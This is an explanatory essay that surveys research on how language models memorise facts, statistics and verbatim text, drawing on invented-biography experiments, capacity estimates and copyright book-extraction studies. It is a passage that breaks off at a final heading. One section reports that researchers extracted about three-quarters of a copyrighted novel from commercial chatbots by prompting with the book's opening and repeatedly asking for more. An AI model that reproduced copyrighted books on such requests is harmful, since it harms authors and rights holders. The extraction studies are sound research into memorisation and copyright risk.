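How accurately a language model recalls an economic figure can depend heavily on the cue. Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, tested whether OpenAI's gpt-6-luna had memorised the University of Michigan's monthly index of consumer sentiment. When given the calendar date, the model recalled the index with a typical error of 0.09 points. They then replaced the dates with a description of economic conditions and news headlines for each of 147 months. The model named the exact month in 81 per cent of attempts, but when asked for the index instead, it was off by 2.2 points on average and by more than one point in 80 of the months.

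The near-perfect result is strong evidence that models can recall more than the gist of an economic series. This series suits exact recall because it is widely reported and has one final value per month. But models often gave the wrong index value even when they had the right period. A user who describes a time loosely may get a less accurate figure than one who gives the month and year.

### Digits and magnitudes

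Models may also produce near misses because they write numbers one token at a time, and nearby values often start with the same digits. In mid-March 2019, for example, the S&P 500 closed in the 2,800s on several consecutive days. Every report of those closes trained models to begin the number with 2 and 8, but only one day's reports supported each particular ending. Models therefore got much more practice with the opening digits than with the later ones, which would favour answers of the right size with the wrong ending.

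A model with three-digit tokens writes the 834 in 2,834 as one token, picked from a thousand possibilities. Its vocabulary doesn't mark 834 as closer to 835 than to 219, so the model has to learn from training which numbers are close together.

Language models seem to learn the size of numbers, at least roughly. Researchers can train a simple formula, called a probe, to predict a number's size from a model's activations. According to *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), probes on Mistral-7B recovered the logarithm of artificial test numbers almost perfectly, but explained only about half of the variation for numbers in scientific papers. On a logarithmic scale, equal ratios are equal distances, so 2.0 and 2.2 are as far apart as 200 and 220. People compare quantities on a similarly compressed scale, according to the review of human number sense in *The Representational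 Geometry of Number* (2026).

Models also represent the digits themselves. In experiments in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), about 80 per cent of Llama 3 8B's wrong answers to sums had just one wrong digit, often not the last. Such an answer looks similar but can be far off in value, as when 347 becomes 447. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that digits were arranged in a circular pattern in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B while it added three-digit numbers. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) describes models treating a number both as a string of digits and as a quantity on a roughly logarithmic scale.

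The two representations would lead to different mistakes. If a model remembers only the rough magnitude, growth of 2.3 per cent might come back as 2.1 or 2.6. If it stores the digits separately and loses one, 2.3 could as easily become 7.3. Claude's GDP errors look more like the first kind, since they lean towards other published values and neighbouring quarters. But the interpretability experiments mostly used small models, and they tested arithmetic or numbers already in the context, not statistics recalled from the weights. For now, there is better evidence that wrong GDP figures come from mixing published versions than from how the model represents numbers internally. Sorting a large set of misremembered statistics by whether they are closer to the truth in value or in digits would be a fairly easy way to find out more.

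## Books reproduced word for word

An economic figure takes only a few tokens to write, so a model has few chances to go wrong. To copy a page of a novel word for word, it must get several hundred tokens right. Some models can still reproduce most of a book this way. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured how much of 200 books each of 14 open-weight models could recite.

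The question comes from copyright lawsuits, such as GEMA's case against OpenAI, in which the two sides dispute whether models store copies. Earlier researchers had mostly reported an average over random passages, which isn't very informative about any one book.

### Measuring what a model can recite

The books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The team drew 100 of the 200 books at random and picked the rest, mixing famous books, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta. For each book and model, they did the following:

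1. Take a stretch of text 100 tokens long and split it into a 50-token prefix and the 50 tokens that follow.
2. Put the prefix in the context and calculate the probability that the model would continue with exactly those next 50 tokens.
3. Count the passage as memorised if that probability is at least 0.1 per cent, or one attempt in a thousand.
4. Move 10 characters further into the book and repeat.

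*The Great Gatsby* has about 271,000 characters, which gives roughly 27,000 overlapping passages. The final score, called coverage, is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one memorised continuation.

The second step doesn't require the model to write anything. The researchers feed it the real passage, read off the probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and multiply:

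P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

If every token had a probability of 90 per cent, the 50-token passage would have a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. To reach the 0.1 per cent threshold, a model must average about 87 per cent per token. A model that simply writes good English falls far short of that average, because most sentences could continue in several ways.

Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives 50 tokens, about 37 words, as the field's accepted minimum match for claiming that a model has memorised a text. A shorter match such as "two cups on the table" may be a coincidence, or the prompt may have supplied the words. Cooper also distinguishes memorisation, where the weights hold the text in some form, from extraction, where the model writes it out. Some memorised text is never extracted, so coverage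 is a minimum estimate of how much the model has memorised.

To check that the threshold did not catch lucky guesses, Cooper and colleagues ran the same procedure on four books that came out in 2025, after Meta had trained Llama 3.1. Only copyright notices and popular quotations passed. In one of those books, all the remaining passages had probabilities less than a trillionth of the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It could reproduce only four small parts of the book, including a passage from the King James Bible and a quotation from Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech, both of which it could have learned elsewhere.

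### Most books barely, a few almost whole

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model from 2024, memorised the most, but even its coverage was below 2 per cent for most titles, and it passed the test on only about 0.6 per cent of random Books3 passages. However, its coverage was 96.3 per cent for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, 49.1 per cent for *The Alchemist*, and effectively complete for George Orwell's *1984*.

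The table compares *Harry Potter* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. It shows the percentage of each book's 50-token passages that a model would reproduce word for word at least as often as the column heading states.

| Model | Book | Once in 100 tries | Once in 10 | Once in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9 | 75.4 | 43.3 |
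| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5 | 15.0 | 4.4 |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The percentage of the book that the model remembers depends on how reliably it has to reproduce the text. The figure in the headline of Understanding AI's *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book* (2025) is close to the one in the last column, while the 96.3 per cent comes from the threshold of one try in a thousand. Either figure surprised the researchers. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor on the team, told the outlet that they had expected something like one or two per cent.

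Reciting 50 tokens after 50 genuine ones is easier than reciting a whole book, because the real text keeps the model's errors from accumulating. Cooper and colleagues tested the harder task by giving Llama 3.1 70B only the opening of the first line, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and letting it continue from its own output. They used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and drops the least probable, rather than sampling. The model tended to stop at the end of each chapter, so they added the next chapter heading whenever it did. The model produced a near-copy of the entire 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in formatting, but the model sometimes wrote "Mom" where the British text has "Mum", and very occasionally it skipped a one-line paragraph.

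The team calls this an extreme case that doesn't represent most of the other books. Results for Toni Morrison's *Beloved* are more typical of a well-known novel, and they depended heavily on the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage was about 12.5 per cent with a 50-token prefix and nearly 80 per cent with 800 tokens. A short prefix can therefore fail to elicit text that a model has memorized. Longer prefixes still did not elicit everything, and the gains shrank as the prefixes grew.

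### Why exact wording is fragile

The product rule applies to short quotations too. A 20-word quotation is about 27 tokens. If each token has a probability of 90 per cent, the model reproduces the quotation exactly about 6 per cent of the time (0.9^27). At 98 per cent per token, it succeeds 58 per cent of the time. To be right 95 times in 100, it needs a probability of about 99.8 per cent per token.

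Real probabilities are uneven, and this is where a quotation and a paraphrase part ways. Suppose that 24 of the 27 tokens are nearly settled, at 99 per cent each, and that in the other three places the author's word competes evenly with a synonym. Suppose too that choosing a synonym doesn't disturb the rest of the sentence. Then:

- exact quotation: 0.99^24 × 0.5^3 ≈ 10 per cent
- quotation or a version with synonyms: 0.99^24 ≈ 79 per cent

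The model gets the meaning right about eight times as often as it gets the exact words right. Seven of the eight possible versions are misquotations, but they all sound like something the author could have written. As with figures, setting the temperature to 0 doesn't help if the wrong word is even slightly more probable than the right one.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found that Llama 1 13B was more likely to produce a near-copy of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* than the exact text. Given the 50 tokens before the passage, the model had a 14.3 per cent chance of continuing with Fitzgerald's exact words. At temperature 0, it would write a near-copy instead. The team defined near-copies as continuations within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces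 one token. Their combined probability was at least 71.6 per cent, five times that of the exact text.

Of 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data, the open model OLMo 2 32B could recite 1.42 per cent exactly and 2.57 per cent to within five edits, by the same one-in-a-thousand standard. The smaller OLMo 2 7B almost never gave the exact text, even of passages it could nearly recite. For half of those passages, the original wording accounted for less than 0.03 per cent of the total probability of the near-copies.

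Some near-misses are trivial. Llama 2 70B had no chance of writing one *Gatsby* passage exactly, but a 78 per cent chance of writing it with one extra space after a dash. Others differ from the original in spelling or slightly in syntax. The researchers suggest that a model may have been trained on several editions of the book, or that its changes may reflect ordinary variation in the language. If editions are the reason, the problem resembles the one with GDP, where the model mixed first estimates with revised figures because both had been published.

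### Chatbots that comply with a plain request

The two studies above tested models that had not yet been trained as chatbots. Companies often try to stop their chatbots from reciting books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in August and September 2025. They gave the chatbots the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then repeatedly asked for more. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied with the plain request.

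Gemini reproduced 76.8 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 70.3 per cent. The researchers counted only near-verbatim passages with at least 100 matching words, in the same order as in the book. The longest passage was 9,070 words for Gemini and 6,337 for Grok. Each figure comes from a single run. For Gemini, the researchers chose the settings that recovered the most of this particular book, so its score is closer to a best case than a typical one.

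Most experiments on other books in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less of the text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, which is still about 3,700 words. It recited *1984* until the twenty-fourth request to continue, when it refused and offered to continue the story in its own way. A low score can therefore result from a refusal as well as from a failure to memorise the text.

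The rest of the models' output often kept the book's plot elements, themes and character names, although Ahmed and colleagues looked at this material only briefly. A reader without the book would have trouble telling where the copying stops, since the invented prose continues the same story in a similar voice. Even the copied stretches contain small substitutions. In a passage of *The Catcher in the Rye* that Grok otherwise followed closely, an old man gets a "big bang" out of buying a blanket, which Grok changed to a "kick". "Kick" is the more common idiom, so it is the kind of word a model's general knowledge of English would supply.

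### Scripture and its translations

The Bible has been copied and quoted far more than any novel, so it should be a favourable case for verbatim recall. Best of AI's *Can LLMs Accurately Recall the Bible* (2024) describes a December 2024 test in which a blogger ran 11 models on six tasks at temperature 0, using the King James Version of 1611 (KJV) and the modern New International Version (NIV).

| Task | Models correct, out of 11 |
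|---|---|
| Name the verse about the earth being filled with the knowledge of God's glory | 11 |
| Quote John 3:16 (NIV) | 10 |
| Quote the whole of Romans 6 (KJV) | 10 |
| Quote Lamentations 3:19–24 (KJV) | 8 |
| Quote the verse that follows a given verse of 2 Chronicles (KJV) | 7 |
| Quote Obadiah 1:16 (NIV) | 3 |

Every model could find a verse from its meaning, including Llama 3.1 8B, which failed four of the five quotation tasks. Only the largest models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed every task.

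How well known a passage is mattered more than its length. Ten models quoted a full chapter of Romans, one of the most studied books of the New Testament, while eight failed on a single verse of Obadiah, a little-read book of prophecy. Six of those eight had the meaning right. One answer began "Just as you have drunk" where the NIV has "Just as you drank", and two others replaced "holy hill" with "holy mountain". GPT-4o mini kept "holy hill" but added the word "swallow", which appears in the King James Version but not in the NIV. Llama 3.3 70B also mixed the two translations in John 3:16, the most famous verse in the set, adding the King James word "begotten" to the NIV text.

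We would expect these mixtures from the product rule. Translations agree closely on meaning and share many words, so where their wording differs, a model has several well-supported ways to continue. Naming the translation in the question should favour one of them, but this was often not enough for smaller models.

The 2024 models are out of date, and six questions make a very small test. Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia, writes in *How to set up your LLM as a Bible study tutor* that chatbots are "stunningly accurate" when they quote the Bible. The worst errors he reports are wrong punctuation at the end of a verse and, once, a missing clause. That is one user's experience, but it fits the trend towards better recall in larger models. *Benchmarking Generative AI on Quranic Knowledge* is a larger test, with 881 multiple-choice questions on 200 verses. It measures whether models understand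 and can identify verses, so a model could do well on it without being able to quote them.

### Repetition, size and predictability

Language models might memorise famous texts more easily because widespread discussion reinforces them, or simply because more copies exist. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) separated these explanations by training their own models and inserting short passages into the training text between 0 and 256 times. Some passages came from popular books in Project Gutenberg, the free library of out-of-copyright works, and others from unpopular ones. At equal numbers of copies, a model with one billion parameters memorised the two groups about equally well, and a model with eight billion memorised the popular books only slightly better.

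So *Harry Potter*'s fame probably leads models to memorise it mainly because its text is repeated, including in pirated copies, excerpts and quotations on other sites. The results for *Beloved* support this. In the 2025 book study, the seven largest models, from several companies, all memorised the same two regions of the novel, and both contain famous quotations that appear all over the internet.

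Wei and colleagues also found that memorisation depends on how often a passage is repeated relative to the size of the training text. With the same number of inserted copies, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than models trained on 100 billion. Models did not retain passages that appeared only in the first quarter of training, but they memorised passages that appeared only in the last quarter better than passages that appeared throughout.

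A passage affects a model before the model can recite it. When 100 billion tokens of training text included four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the larger model gave the passage a measurably higher probability, but it began to recite the passage verbatim only at 16 copies. At high repetition, models trained on many rewordings of an invented biography recalled its details from the person's name alone more accurately than models trained on identical copies. Varied wording seems to strengthen memory for the facts without teaching any one version of the text.

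Huang and colleagues argue that most apparent cases of a model memorising a passage it has seen only once are illusions. They sampled passages that a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters could recite and found that 94 per cent occurred at least once in every 5 million training examples. When they checked the rest by hand, more than half were templates whose changing parts were already in the prompt. The others were variants of more common text, obvious patterns such as number sequences, or combinations of frequent phrases. When they inserted a new passage just once, the same model could afterwards continue it for about 12 tokens at best, well short of the 50 that researchers usually require.

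Predictable text is also easier to memorise. Huang and colleagues shuffled the tokens in their passages, and in all but one of the model versions they compared, the shuffled text was harder to memorise than the original. They also found that only some tokens in a recited passage depended on the memorised opening, while the model produced the others through ordinary language prediction. This fits the product rule, because grammar and context already make many tokens in a normal sentence nearly certain, and repetition has to raise the probability of only the rest.

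Larger models memorise more, partly because they have more storage capacity. Cooper and colleagues counted 240 passages of *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 2 7B could reproduce exactly or almost exactly, 535 for the 13B version and 4,324 for the 70B version. But models of similar size can differ widely. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 3.9 per cent for DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B. Training on more text doesn't necessarily reduce memorisation of a given book either. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, far more than earlier versions, yet it memorised more of particular books than earlier Llama models of similar size. A bigger collection may also hold more copies of popular books, though the book study did not test this.

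### Completing passages that developers have removed

Exact repetition in the training data does not fully explain verbatim memory. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences whose second half the models could complete exactly from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training text and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the sequences.

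This happened partly because many sequences had near-duplicates that the deletion missed. One was the opening of the Declaration of Independence with "(and women)" added after "all men". Deleting exact copies of the altered passage leaves the standard version, which is all over the web. Other sequences were predictable from their pattern, such as a list of months or a table of bulk discounts. When the team deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, the new models completed only about 1 per cent of the sequences, most of them predictable patterns. The researchers found no case of a model composing original prose that happened to match the missing text. The tests required only 25 tokens of exact continuation, half the usual minimum for claiming memorisation, which probably made leftover completions more common.

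Liu and colleagues then showed that a model can learn exact wording from damaged copies alone. They took texts of about 250 tokens, such as a recent news article or blog post, and made up to 2,000 versions of each, replacing different tokens at random. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce one of the originals verbatim when half of the tokens in each version were random. This raises a doubt about Goldfish Loss, the method that Apertus's developers used to prevent verbatim recall by leaving tokens out of the training signal. If a text exists in many slightly different copies, the model could learn from some copies the tokens left out of others. A publisher that has its edition of a book removed from a training set can't be sure that a model won't learn the wording, as long as other editions and long quotations remain.

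## Training models on invented biographies

A publisher can't easily trace where else its wording appears, and facts are harder to trace because each source may phrase them differently. A model may see a country's fertility rate in a table, a news story and a textbook, for example. Researchers avoid this problem by training models on biographies of invented people. A model can't have read about an invented person anywhere else, so the researchers know every fact about that person, every sentence that stated it and how often the model saw it.

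Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people. Each had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, subject studied, employer and city of work. Software drew the values at random, except for the city of work, which followed from the employer. It then wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, using one of about 50 templates for each sentence. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on 2 October 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and works for Meta in Menlo Park.

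### Memorised but not answerable

The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth date of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half, counting only exact answers. The model had seen no questions about the second half, so it had to draw the answers from their biographies.

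In the simplest version, each person had one biography, with the six sentences always in the same order. The model memorised these texts almost perfectly. Given the text before a fact, it predicted the fact's first token correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the second group correctly. A model with 682 million parameters, or nearly 7,000 for each person, also failed after 1,350 passes through the text, so the failure was not due to a lack of capacity or repetition.

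The model did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, getting 33 per cent correct. To find out why position mattered, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to predict each attribute from the model's activations at different points in the biography. The probes could hardly ever identify the employer just after the name, but almost always could just before the employer appeared. The model had learned to associate an employer, such as Meta, with the combination of name, birth date, birth city, university and subject. A question supplies only the name, which wasn't enough for the model to recall the rest.

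Varying the biographies fixed the problem, as this table of average scores shows.

| What the model read about each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One biography, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7 |
| One biography, sentences in a random order | 4.4 |
| Five biographies in different words, fixed order | 41 |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70 |
| Five biographies in different words and random orders | 96.6 |

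When the order changes, the employer sometimes comes right after the name and sometimes after the university, so the name is the only clue that works in every version. The probes confirmed this in the last version in the table, where they could identify all six attributes almost perfectly as soon as the model had read the name.

Adding varied biographies of some people also improved the model's recall of facts about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five varied biographies, to the training text. Accuracy on the original people, who still had only one biography each, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 per cent. Adding general text from books and Wikipedia instead did not help, so the model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies how to attach facts of this kind to names.

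The 9.7 per cent is a worst case, because real training text restates facts and contains many questions with answers. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the others, even though each person had only one biography. But a statistic that appears once, in one row of one table, is close to the worst case. This supports the guess that models recall British figures better than Nigerian ones because journalists and researchers restate the British ones more often, which gives the model more repetitions and more varied cues.

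### How many bits a fact takes

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking out one of n equally likely values takes log2(n) bits, so if the century of someone's birth is known:

- the decade takes log2(10) ≈ 3.3 bits
- the year takes log2(100) ≈ 6.6 bits
- the exact day takes log2(36,525) ≈ 15.2 bits

Specifying the decade therefore takes about a fifth as much information as specifying the full date. A model that has learned only the decade gives a plausible birth date that is right about once in 3,653 tries.

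The invented birth dates cover two centuries, with 28 days in every month, which makes 67,200 possible dates, or 16 bits. A whole biography contains 47.6 bits, counting a randomly chosen pronoun and leaving out the city of work. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used this to measure how much models can store. They trained models of between 1 million and 500 million parameters on up to 10 million people and calculated

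capacity = (bits learned about all the people) ÷ (number of parameters)

The drop in the training penalty measures how many bits a model has learned. A model that knows only the list of possible values has a penalty of 47.6 bits on one person's facts. If training reduces the penalty to 7.6 bits, the model has learned 40 bits about that person. The full calculation also counts the names.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. The facts about 10 million people come to about 480 million bits, so a model would need around 240 million parameters to learn them. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training had almost no effect on how much the models stored, but rounding to 4 bits cut it by more than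 half.

Irrelevant text reduced what the model stored more than lack of repetition did. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training tokens with biographies drawn from a pool of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or never. The people of interest still appeared 100 times each, but the model stored about 20 times less about them. When they appeared 1,000 times each, it stored only 1.3 times less. Filler that described the same 1,000 people over and over did no harm. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful biography cut the loss from 20-fold to twofold, because the model learned which texts contained facts worth storing. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that developers could get a similar effect by starting each web page with its site's address.

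They also estimate that a well-trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. This assumes about 1,000 exposures to each fact, which obscure facts don't get. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much lower estimate of capacity from Lu and colleagues, who calculated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take about 1,000 billion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

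### Capacity and the size of the training text

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models of up to 20 million parameters on random sequences of 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token contained 11 bits and each sequence 704. No part of a random sequence helps predict the rest, so a model can reduce its penalty only by memorising. As the researchers added sequences, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at the model's capacity.

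The two figures probably differ because the models had different tasks. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, but their models also had to learn how the sentences worked and connect each fact to a name across many wordings. The random-sequence models only had to continue an exact string, and every token counted towards the total. Morris and colleagues say the 2-bit figure came from rounding the weights, but Allen-Zhu and Li calculated it from the training penalty and used rounding as a further test. Neither team tried the other's task. Since both used small models and artificial data, 2 to 4 bits per parameter is only a rough guide to what a commercial model can hold.

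Repetition also mattered for random sequences. A model trained on the largest collection, 8 million sequences, stored only a little over half as much as one trained on smaller collections. At the training length Morris and colleagues report, it would have seen each sequence about 250 times. They expected longer training to close the gap.

Their example of a modern model has 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, which matches the smallest of Meta's first Llama 3.1 models. English takes roughly four bytes per token, so:

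- capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter: 8 billion × 3.6 ÷ 8 = 3.6 gigabytes
- capacity at 2 bits per parameter: 8 billion × 2 ÷ 8 = 2 gigabytes
- training text: 15 trillion × 4 = 60 terabytes

The text is between 17,000 and 30,000 times larger than the model's estimated capacity. Morris and colleagues put the text at around 7 terabytes, but that would be less than half a byte per token. Even at the higher capacity estimate, the model has room for only one bit per 520 tokens, or about a page of print. Storing an exact birth date takes as many bits as the model has for 15 pages, and storing only the decade takes as many as it has for three.

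Much of the text repeats itself, so the model doesn't need to store all 60 terabytes. But even if perfect compression shrank the text tenfold, it would still be over 1,600 times too large to fit in the model. Larger models can store more, but their developers also train them on enormous collections of text.

### Why common patterns win

The training penalty for a token is −log2(p), where p is the probability the model gave it. If the model gives the correct digit a probability of one in ten, the penalty is 3.3 bits. If it has learned the digit, the penalty is close to zero. So learning a digit saves at most about 3.3 bits each time that digit appears.

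If two articles print the housing charity's figure of 37 per cent, learning it saves about 2 × 6.6 = 13 bits over the whole of training. If learning how English sentences about percentages usually run saves half a bit in each of 10 million sentences, it saves 5 million bits, and the model can use the same weights every time. Learning the gist of the report saves an amount in between, since the link between high rents and calls for social housing helps with thousands of other articles.

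Training does not add up these savings in advance. It adjusts the weights towards 37 only twice, and millions of later adjustments change the same weights for other purposes. Common patterns survive because the adjustments towards them continue.

Morris and colleagues found that models trained on a small collection of real web text memorised particular passages. Once the collection outgrew a model's capacity, the model memorised less of each passage and became better at predicting text it had never seen. They suggest that a model that can no longer store passages separately has to save space by sharing information between them. Shared information is, almost by definition, what many texts have in common, so it leaves out an exact figure that appears in only one report.

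### How the facts arrive

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked how a model learns facts from the start of training. They used similar invented people and a model with 44 million parameters, and generated a new biography each time a person came up. For each person, they held out 5 of the 25 templates for each attribute and used them for testing, so the model couldn't succeed by reciting sentences from its training text.

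Learning went through three phases. Very early on, the model learned which values each attribute could take, so it could complete "was born on" with a well-formed date, but not reliably the correct one. Its performance then plateaued for a long time before it began to connect particular people with their attributes. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, probably because the model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the facts belong to the name.

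A model on the plateau gives answers of the right kind, but they are incorrect. Large models may stay in a similar state for obscure subjects, able to produce a plausible infant mortality rate for a district but not the correct one. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because all the people in its basic version appeared equally often.

During the plateau, the model was developing the mechanism it needed for recall. Language models use a process called attention to weight earlier tokens when predicting the next one. At first, the model attended mostly to the words that indicate the type of fact, such as "was born on", and it gradually came to attend to the name. To test whether this gradual shift caused the plateau, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the new model did not plateau.

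They then varied how often people appeared, since real text mentions some people far more than others. The person ranked i in popularity came up in proportion to

1 / i^α

where α = 0 means that everyone appears equally often, and a higher α means more inequality. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, with 64,000 people, the most popular person appears about 2,300 times as often as the least popular. Frequent repetition of a few people helped the model to build its recall machinery sooner, but after that it learned the rare people more slowly. The best results came from starting with a small group and then showing everyone equally often. This partly explains why celebrities helped the others in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

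The model also began to hallucinate when it began to learn. Before that, when asked about people who were not in its training data, it spread its probabilities over all the possible values. Once it had learned about some people in the data, it gave people outside it specific, wrong attributes with too much confidence, though less than for the people it had learned about.

When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a trained model on biographies of new people, its recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The damage grew with the number of new people. Mixing biographies of the original people into the fine-tuning text helped recall recover but did not prevent the early drop. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, so the researchers attribute the loss to the model's feed-forward layers, where other work has located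 much of its factual memory. A tiny network without attention showed the same collapse.

Models forget less sharply in ordinary pretraining, because the text doesn't switch abruptly from one set of facts to another. Zucchet and colleagues cite an experiment by Chang and colleagues in which the probability a large language model gave to a fact rose a little at each encounter and fell gradually in between. Whether the text changes abruptly or not, a model that sees a figure a few times early in training has a long time to forget it, as happened with the early passages in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

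### Recognising a sentence and reciting it

Orhan (2023), in *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, tested what language models remember after seeing a text one, two or three times. He took 19 existing models, with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters, and trained them on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to be in their original training text.

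The models could recognize a sentence after one exposure. Orhan paired each sentence with a near-copy and checked which one the model gave the higher probability. Accuracy was very high even in the hardest version, where the copies differed by a single synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". When prompted with the first half of a sentence, no model came close to reciting the second half reliably after one exposure, but most recited it almost perfectly after three.

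The results differ because recognising a sentence requires less of the model than reciting it. To recognise the sentence, the model only has to give "obligation" a slightly higher probability than "duty". To recite it, the model has to rank the right token first at every step. A single exposure can therefore leave traces of the exact wording in the weights, not just the meaning, even if the model cannot produce that wording.

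When Orhan continued training one of the models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters, on sentences from news articles, its ability to recite the blog sentences dropped steeply over about ten updates and then declined slowly. It could still recite a few after 100,000 updates. Recognition held up much better. Recitation of random strings of words fell to chance after about ten updates.

Three exposures in Orhan's experiment and 1,000 in Allen-Zhu and Li's are compatible because the conditions differed. Orhan chose training settings that maximised memory and tested the models immediately, before any further training. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, facts about millions of invented people nearly filled the model's capacity. The rapid decline after ten updates shows that three exposures would have little effect if they came far apart in a real training run.

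Later work also found that models can recognize passages they cannot recite. Some of the models that Morris and colleagues trained could distinguish their training passages from unseen ones with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing, but completed none of them. Their formula predicts that models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as current ones are, can't even recognize an average passage better than by guessing. Huang and colleagues' test of a single insertion supports the same conclusion.

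### Models that learn numbers first

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, trained a 355-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text and found that it memorised nouns, proper nouns and numerals noticeably faster than verbs and adjectives. This seems to contradict the idea that exact figures are hard for models.

They suggest that names and numbers identify a passage, much as a reference number identifies a file. To test this, they put a unique number in front of every training example, and a smaller model memorised the text faster. Some of the gain came from adding these numbers to the model's vocabulary, and putting them in front of the examples brought more.

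Their test differs from a factual question in two ways. First, it counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it first after the exact text that came before it in training. Allen-Zhu and Li's model scored over 99 per cent under that condition and then couldn't answer questions. Second, the collection was small, at 103 million tokens, and the model was trained on it many times. By the capacity estimates above, a model of this size has room for 7 to 12 bits per token, enough to store every number in the text, compared with one bit per 520 tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model.

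The result still shows that numbers aren't inherently difficult to memorise, since models learn them early when there is enough space and repetition. This makes it more likely that large models' errors with statistics come from each figure appearing too rarely and in too few contexts. Even in this experiment, the model learned where a numeral belonged before it learned which numeral it was.

Tirumala and colleagues also measured forgetting, by showing a model a batch of text once and then returning to normal training. Its memory of the batch dropped quickly and then levelled off, and larger models settled at a higher level. Showing the batch several times in a row raised that level, but spacing out the repetitions made almost no difference.

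*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traced when the ability to memorise develops. Most of the mechanisms, including a shared one in the model's first layer, formed in roughly the first 10,000 training steps. Later training mostly refined and maintained existing memories. This agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that the mechanisms form before the model learns most of the facts. It fits less easily with the results of Wei and colleagues, whose models were best at memorising passages that appeared only near the end of training. Perhaps a model can use mechanisms formed early to memorise passages it sees late, but neither experiment tested this.

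### The blurry JPEG

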